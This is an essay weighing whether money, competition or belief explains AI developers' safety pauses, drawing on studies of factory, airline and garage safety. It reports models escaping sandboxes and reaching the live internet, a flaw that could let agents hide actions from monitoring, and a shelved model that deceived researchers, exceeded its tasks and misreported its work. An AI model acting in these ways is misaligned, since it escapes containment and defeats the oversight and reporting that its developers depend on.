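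The refusal is a less demanding test because Anthropic had already closed its $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier. But it was preparing to go public, and it kept both limits through a private round in May and its IPO in November. Keeping the limits is weaker evidence than the original refusal. Hegseth said in June that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever", so by then giving in might not have won the business back.

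Suppose a company in Anthropic's position would refuse with probability 0.1 if the strong version of the capital explanation were true, and 0.4 if the weaker one were. The refusal would then lower the probability of the strong version from 0.5 to 0.2. The refusal is also some evidence against the competition account, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also had Pentagon contracts and could take over the work. However, both limits concerned what a customer could do with Claude, and a company might keep such limits while cutting its own safety testing.

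### OpenAI's paused training and shelved model

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, both times after its models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face breach in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, though the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

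OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It also had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

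OpenAI judged for itself that it was safe to resume training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

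In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

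OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It rated the new model "critical" for cyber risk and "high" for the ability to speed up AI development, a first for one of its public models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI was evidently willing to hold back a model that did not follow instructions, but unwilling to stop releasing models with dangerous capabilities.

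OpenAI's finances set rough limits on what all this cost. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It spent about $20.9 billion in 92 days, or an average of about $2.5 billion every 11 days. The September pause could have wasted only part of that, because OpenAI kept serving customers and used a lot of computing to attack its own defences.

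The shelved model would have come out 17 to 47 days before its replacement. If it had raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, a hypothetical figure, the delay would have cost the company $92 million to $255 million in sales.

### Anthropic's pause before its IPO

Anthropic also had to report that test versions of its models had got into other organisations' systems. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it was preparing to sell shares.

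This was visible restraint during fundraising, but it affected only part of Anthropic's training, and how much the company gave up is unclear. Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it accepted a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft, although this also protected its most valuable property.

| Decision | How long | Cost | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its military limits | Since February 2026 | $200m contract, plus unknown lost sales | 0.7% of its February round; 0.6% of its revenue for January–September |
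| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Unknown | |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, ended 1 October | Well under $2.5bn in spending | 8% of the $30bn it wanted to raise, at the very most |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced on 17 November | $92m–$255m on the assumption above | Under 1% of the $30bn |
| Anthropic pauses risky environments | Several weeks | Unknown | Its IPO raised $81.3bn |

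The Anthropic revenue figure, $33.2 billion in nine months, comes from Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

### How investors and customers reacted

The largest cost of the pauses might have been a worse deal with investors, which the direct costs don't include. OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In early November it closed on $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The total later reached $15 billion. If the pauses caused even a tenth of the $150 billion difference in valuation, they cost OpenAI's owners $15 billion, far more than the lost sales.

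There is little sign that investors marked the company down for its caution. Hindustan Times attributes the lower valuation to a slump in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and possible obstacles to building them after the midterm elections. Prospective buyers also lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, which suggests that something was affecting the whole industry. This comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic had paused some training. Both companies had shown caution and called for slower development, so investors might have marked both down for it.

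Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price. Two months earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Investors may have decided that caution was worth paying for, or they may not have expected a slowdown. The prospectus gave them reason to doubt that one would happen. On thezvi's reading, it played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

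Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some startups that use their models. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter. thezvi considered that disappointing by the company's standards, but he blamed the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's.

### Other reasons for restraint

Fear of liability explains the training pauses well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. A company that knew its agents could escape and kept running them would have a hard time defending itself. Insurance might not help much, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging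 that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

Liability does not explain the Pentagon refusal nearly as well. Anthropic refused before anyone had reported harm from the uses it objected to, and the refusal led to two lawsuits that the company could have avoided.

Regulators' attention likewise explains some of these decisions better than others. After the intrusions, a company that stopped voluntarily could hope to avoid harsher rules, and OpenAI had already made promises about safety oversight to two state attorneys general. But Anthropic knew its refusal would anger the government.

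Reputation can explain both kinds of decision. AI researchers applauded Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, and a company that competes to hire them gains from their approval. Google's employees had shown in 2018 how much trouble a military contract could cause. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for businesses, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to keep customers even if safety had not been a concern. However, Anthropic told investors that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whichever side won.

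A reputation for safety may also attract investors, in which case the need for money could lead a company either to drop a safety rule or to keep it. The capital explanation would then fit both outcomes, and it could not be tested unless its supporters said in advance which kinds of restraint investors like. They might predict, for example, that investors welcome limits that cost under 1% of revenue and object to anything that delays a flagship model for months. The decisions in the table fit that prediction, but so far they test only the part about low-cost limits.

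The prospectus is some evidence against the idea that investors reward costly safety measures. If Anthropic had expected them to, it would have had good reason to emphasise its willingness to accept those costs, but thezvi found that it did the opposite. Lawyers may have insisted on modest wording, though.

### Why restraint after an incident proves little

Even a company that cared only about profit might pause after an incident. Before one, a pause has a definite cost, but its benefit depends on a forecast that people inside the company may dispute. Afterwards, nobody disputes that the danger is real. Another breach could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and engineers need time to repair the defences anyway.

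Suppose that after a serious breach, a company that puts safety first would pause with probability 0.95 and one that puts profit first with probability 0.80. A pause would then be only weak evidence that a company puts safety first, since a safety-first company is about 1.2 times as likely to pause. If the probabilities before any breach were 0.30 and 0.03, a pause at that stage would be much stronger evidence, since a safety-first company would be 10 times as likely to pause.

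Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed breaches, and both were short. Eleven days is 3% of a year, whereas Amodei wrote in his essay that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either training pause, because the company acted on internal tests before any customer had used the model. But it shelved the model in the same month as a breach, when another breach would have been especially damaging. The Pentagon refusal is the only one of these decisions that did not follow an incident the company itself had caused.

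### Whether more money makes restraint easier

A company with years of cash can risk displeasing investors, unlike one that will soon run out of money. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in June and expected about $79.4 billion from its IPO, for a total of about $211 billion. Its revenue rose by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month pause had prevented all of that growth, the lost sales would have equalled about 2.5% of that cash.

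On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and said its stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". If money strengthens that resolve, a shortage of it may have weakened the resolve in the past, which would fit the capital explanation. But Amodei gave up nothing by making the promise, and according to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will not slow frontier AI development alone.

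OpenAI also needed money less urgently than its search for $30 billion suggests. It had raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for almost three years, although it also has to pay for data centres. Both companies therefore showed restraint when they could afford to. Their decisions count against the strong version of the capital explanation, but we can infer little from them about what either company would do if it were short of money.

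Abundant capital also brings new obligations. thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly four times its cash after the IPO, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing for years. It could stop for a few months much more easily than it could slow down permanently. Public shareholders may also become impatient. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

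Anthropic would face a much harder test than any before its IPO if it had to delay a model for months because of a predicted danger, rather than to fix a breach, while rivals released theirs.

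## How studies of other industries separated money, competition and belief

Economists who study factories, airlines and garages have thousands of cases to compare. Sometimes they also have a natural experiment, an event outside a company's control that changes one suspected cause but leaves the others roughly unchanged.

Researchers often analyse a natural experiment by comparing the change at affected companies with the change at similar, unaffected ones. Suppose injuries fall from 50 to 44 per thousand workers at companies that received a windfall, and from 50 to 48 at companies that did not. Researchers would then attribute four of the six avoided injuries to the windfall. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the windfall, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years.

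### Cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, asked whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money. They used US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. Safety spending seemed a likely target for cuts because its benefits come slowly and managers find it hard to value the accidents it prevents.

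When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. Better-run companies may have had both more cash and safer workplaces.

They therefore used three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The injury figures in the table are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is 14.6% of assets.

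| Event | Companies affected | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Those with profits abroad, which they could bring home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Result weakens when compared within industries |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
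| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 companies |

Each result has problems, but a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all three, because companies exposed to one event were hardly more or less likely to be exposed to another. The percentages are partly extrapolated. The tax holiday affected foreign profits worth about 4% of assets, and the measured drop in injuries was only about 2.4%. Cohn and Wardlaw scaled up that drop to show what a larger change in cash might do, and they warn readers to treat these effect sizes cautiously.

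An AI company would provide similar evidence if it suddenly gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to its models and then changed how carefully it tested them. No public case fits well. Anthropic's IPO raised a lot of cash, but Anthropic chose the timing, and what investors paid reflected how they expected it to do against its rivals. The unexpectedly high share price was closer to a windfall, but it raised only about $5 billion more than the same shares would have at $78, the top of the target range. That was about 2% of the company's cash after the sale. The Pentagon's blacklisting threatened Anthropic's income and not its rivals', but Anthropic's own refusal provoked it.

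### Money from investors and money from sales

Money can affect safety differently depending on its source. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term swings in world metal prices to study safety at US metal mines. A higher price gives a mine more money, but it also makes each hour of lost production more expensive.

Injuries and safety violations at mines rose substantially when prices rose. But injuries fell when an event increased a mine's cash flow without making production more valuable. A shortage of money made mines less safe, but the incentive to produce while prices were high usually mattered more. Mines sell at a world price and rarely take customers from one another, so the study leaves out much of the competition AI companies face.

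Booming demand for an AI model resembles a high metal price. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 gave the company more money to survive a delay but also made each month of delay more expensive. Money from investors is closer to the mines' extra cash flow, unless it comes with revenue targets. If AI companies behave like mines, new investment could make them more careful, while fast-growing sales could make them less careful. Amodei's claim that stronger finances strengthen Anthropic's resolve may therefore depend on whether the money comes from investors or sales. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how long Anthropic tested each model, which the company doesn't publish.

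### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines have more accidents after less profitable years. She followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. This kept her from treating losses caused by an accident as a cause of it.

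When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so it probably doesn't arise just because some airlines have managers who are good at both safety and making money.

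However, Rose had no outside event that changed profits, so something else, such as the loss of experienced managers, might have both lowered an airline's profits and increased its accidents. The link between lower profits and more accidents was strongest among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may leave them less freedom to cut safety spending.

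Accidents were so rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, that Rose also studied incidents, which are dangerous events that don't cause serious injury or damage. In the 1980s, airlines reported 87 incidents and only three accidents per million departures. Small and medium-sized airlines again did worse, reporting more incidents after less profitable years, but large airlines reported more after profitable ones. Rose warns that incident figures depend on how fully each airline reports, since a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

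AI companies have incidents too, such as models escaping their sandboxes during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several in 2026, which gives outsiders the start of a record. But outsiders don't know how many incidents each company left out or how hard it looked for them, so a company that carefully searched its logs could appear more dangerous than one that never checked.

A later study by Madsen found a more complicated relationship between profit and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that the 133 US airlines he analysed from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This suggests that the danger is greatest close to the goal, where a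 small saving can decide whether managers reach it.

### Investors' forecasts and injuries

A study of investor expectations found the same danger when companies were close to a target. Stock-market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors can drive down a company's share price over even a tiny miss. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's summary of their own research, gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

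Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to workplace injuries. They combined injury data from the US safety regulator with companies' financial results, then compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Companies that only just meet a forecast are more likely to have made a special effort to do so.

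These companies had injury rates about 12% higher than the others. Injuries were also linked to unusual cuts in optional spending and to higher output per worker. Managers may have saved money on training and supervision, and staff may have worked faster or longer. The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

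The main weakness is that companies weren't randomly assigned to the group that just beat the forecast. A company working at full capacity might have more accidents and also narrowly beat the forecast, even if its managers never thought about analysts. The comparison could also understate the effect, because a company that cut safety spending but still missed the forecast counts as part of the comparison group.

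Even if pressure causes the whole difference in injuries, about 100 of every 112 injuries at companies that just met their target would have happened anyway. Similarly, investors could influence AI companies' safety decisions on average without causing most individual reversals.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so analysts' forecasts have had little time to affect it. Researchers could later check whether the company shortens tests or relaxes rules in quarters when it narrowly meets expectations. OpenAI has no public shareholders, so it doesn't face the same pressure. Google and Meta have long faced analysts' forecasts, but most of their earnings come from advertising, and an advertising shortfall might put little pressure on a safety team.

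### Competition in vehicle testing

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies car emissions testing in New York State, an industry where competition can be measured street by street. The state requires the tests and lets private garages carry them out at a fixed price. The garages also sell repairs, and drivers are 11% less likely to return the next year if a garage fails their car, so garages have a reason to pass cars that should fail.

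The researchers used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the cars' make, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each additional rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

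Bennett and colleagues then looked for signs that the garages were cheating to keep customers. On cars built before 2001, mechanics could more easily erase the record of a fault without the test showing it. Nearby rivals raised the pass rate for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. They also did not affect results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New garages responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

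Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they can't lose customers. The researchers used them as a comparison group that competition shouldn't affect, and having more garages nearby did not make them more lenient. But Bennett and colleagues' figures imply that these garages' pass rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each extra neighbour, which competition can't explain. These garages may have differed from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Owners also choose where to open a garage, and the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it.

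This is still strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety check even when capital dependence is not a cause. The garages wanted repair work and did not need lenient tests to impress investors.

An AI company's closest equivalent to a police garage is a model that only its own staff use. If the company tested its public models less thoroughly than equally capable internal ones, especially just before a rival's launch, competition would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because internal models also speed up research, which helps the company keep up with rivals. Outsiders can't make this comparison yet because companies don't publish testing times for both kinds of model.

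The finding about new garages might also apply to xAI, a late entrant that committed the clearest breach among the AI cases. But one company can't establish a pattern, and xAI differs from its older rivals in many other ways.

### Personal choices as evidence of belief

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought that bankers had knowingly sold mortgage investments that were bound to fail. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at when mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of packaging loans such as mortgages into investments, bought and sold their own homes. If these managers knew in 2004–2006 that house prices would crash, they had good reason to sell their homes or put off buying.

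On average, the managers neither timed the market nor acted cautiously. Some groups aggressively increased their own exposure to housing. A preliminary version of the study, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012), found little sign that the managers did better than people who had no inside knowledge. Real estate lawyers, who knew about property but worked outside the securitisation business, made better decisions about their own homes.

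The managers' decisions about their own homes are better evidence of what they believed than anything they could have said afterwards, because a mistake would cost them their own money. But people also buy homes because they have children or change jobs, and large bonuses might have led managers to buy bigger houses whatever they thought about prices. Mid-level managers may not have shared the views of the executives who set policy.

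The study also can't rule out motivated reasoning. Managers whose income depended on mortgages may have found it easier to believe that housing was safe, and then bought homes because they believed it. The lawyers' better results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that lawyers had better information. The home purchases are evidence against deliberate deception, but they don't show that the managers would have held the same belief if their income hadn't depended on mortgages.

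The researchers could use home purchases in 2005 to study beliefs about house prices because the decision to buy depended on those beliefs. It is harder to find a personal choice that reveals whether AI executives think a pause would be futile. Many hold shares in their companies, and US law requires senior executives of listed companies to disclose when they trade those shares. The law now covers Anthropic's leaders, so this evidence will start to accumulate. But an executive who thinks AI is very dangerous could still keep their shares because they expect it to be profitable, so the disclosures will reveal little about their views on a pause.

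Employees' willingness to give up money could be better evidence of what they believe. An employee who thinks a company has become reckless might leave before receiving all their promised shares, and one who thinks it is responsible might stay for less pay than a rival offers. Neither choice is clear evidence, since people also leave because of burnout and stay because they like their colleagues. Researchers would need data on how much each person gave up, covering many employees rather than a few well-known critics.

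### An experiment on self-serving judgement

Laboratory experiments can test directly whether having a stake in a question changes what people believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave volunteers the case file from a lawsuit over a road accident. Each volunteer played either the injured person or the defendant, predicted what a judge would award, and then tried to negotiate a settlement.

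Some volunteers learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. They all read the same evidence, but when they knew their side first, the two sides' predictions were further apart and the pairs were less likely to settle. Wanting to win seems to have affected how they interpreted the evidence. The study's main weakness is that volunteers in a short exercise had little at stake and no experienced colleagues to challenge them.

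An AI company could cheaply run a similar experiment by giving two groups of staff the same borderline test results and telling only one group that a finding of danger would delay a release. If that group judged the model safer than the other group did, the result would be direct evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a pause commitment distorts risk assessment. It would not show whether the leaders who removed the commitment were reasoning in the same self-serving way. No AI company appears to have published such an experiment.

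### Obstacles to studying AI companies

Cohn and Wardlaw worried that their oil study covered only 19 companies, and there are far fewer frontier developers. Researchers could get more data by counting each model release separately, but the same few executives make the decisions within each company, so twenty releases from one developer provide much less independent evidence than twenty companies would.

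The effects of financial pressure are also harder to detect when harms are rare. Suppose pressure increased serious AI incidents by 12%, the same difference that Caskey and Ozel found for injuries. A researcher would need at least 1,200 incidents, split between periods with and without pressure, to distinguish that increase reliably from chance. At a hypothetical rate of ten incidents a year, that would take 120 years. A much larger effect would be detectable sooner, and so might an effect on common events such as skipped tests, if companies disclosed them.

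Outsiders also can't see how much effort companies put into safety. Even industrial companies generally don't track their safety spending, so Cohn and Wardlaw had to measure injuries instead. Counting safety violations can give a different answer. They cite a small earlier study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer violations at companies with more debt. They also point out that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule. An AI company could similarly give its testers less time while still completing every test its framework requires.

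Finally, researchers have no comparison group of frontier developers unaffected by the suspected causes. They could compare companies that had foreign profits in 2004 with companies that didn't, but a major AI release puts pressure on every frontier developer at once, and a slump in AI shares makes it harder for all of them to raise money. Even an event that hits only one developer can affect the others, since they may copy its response.
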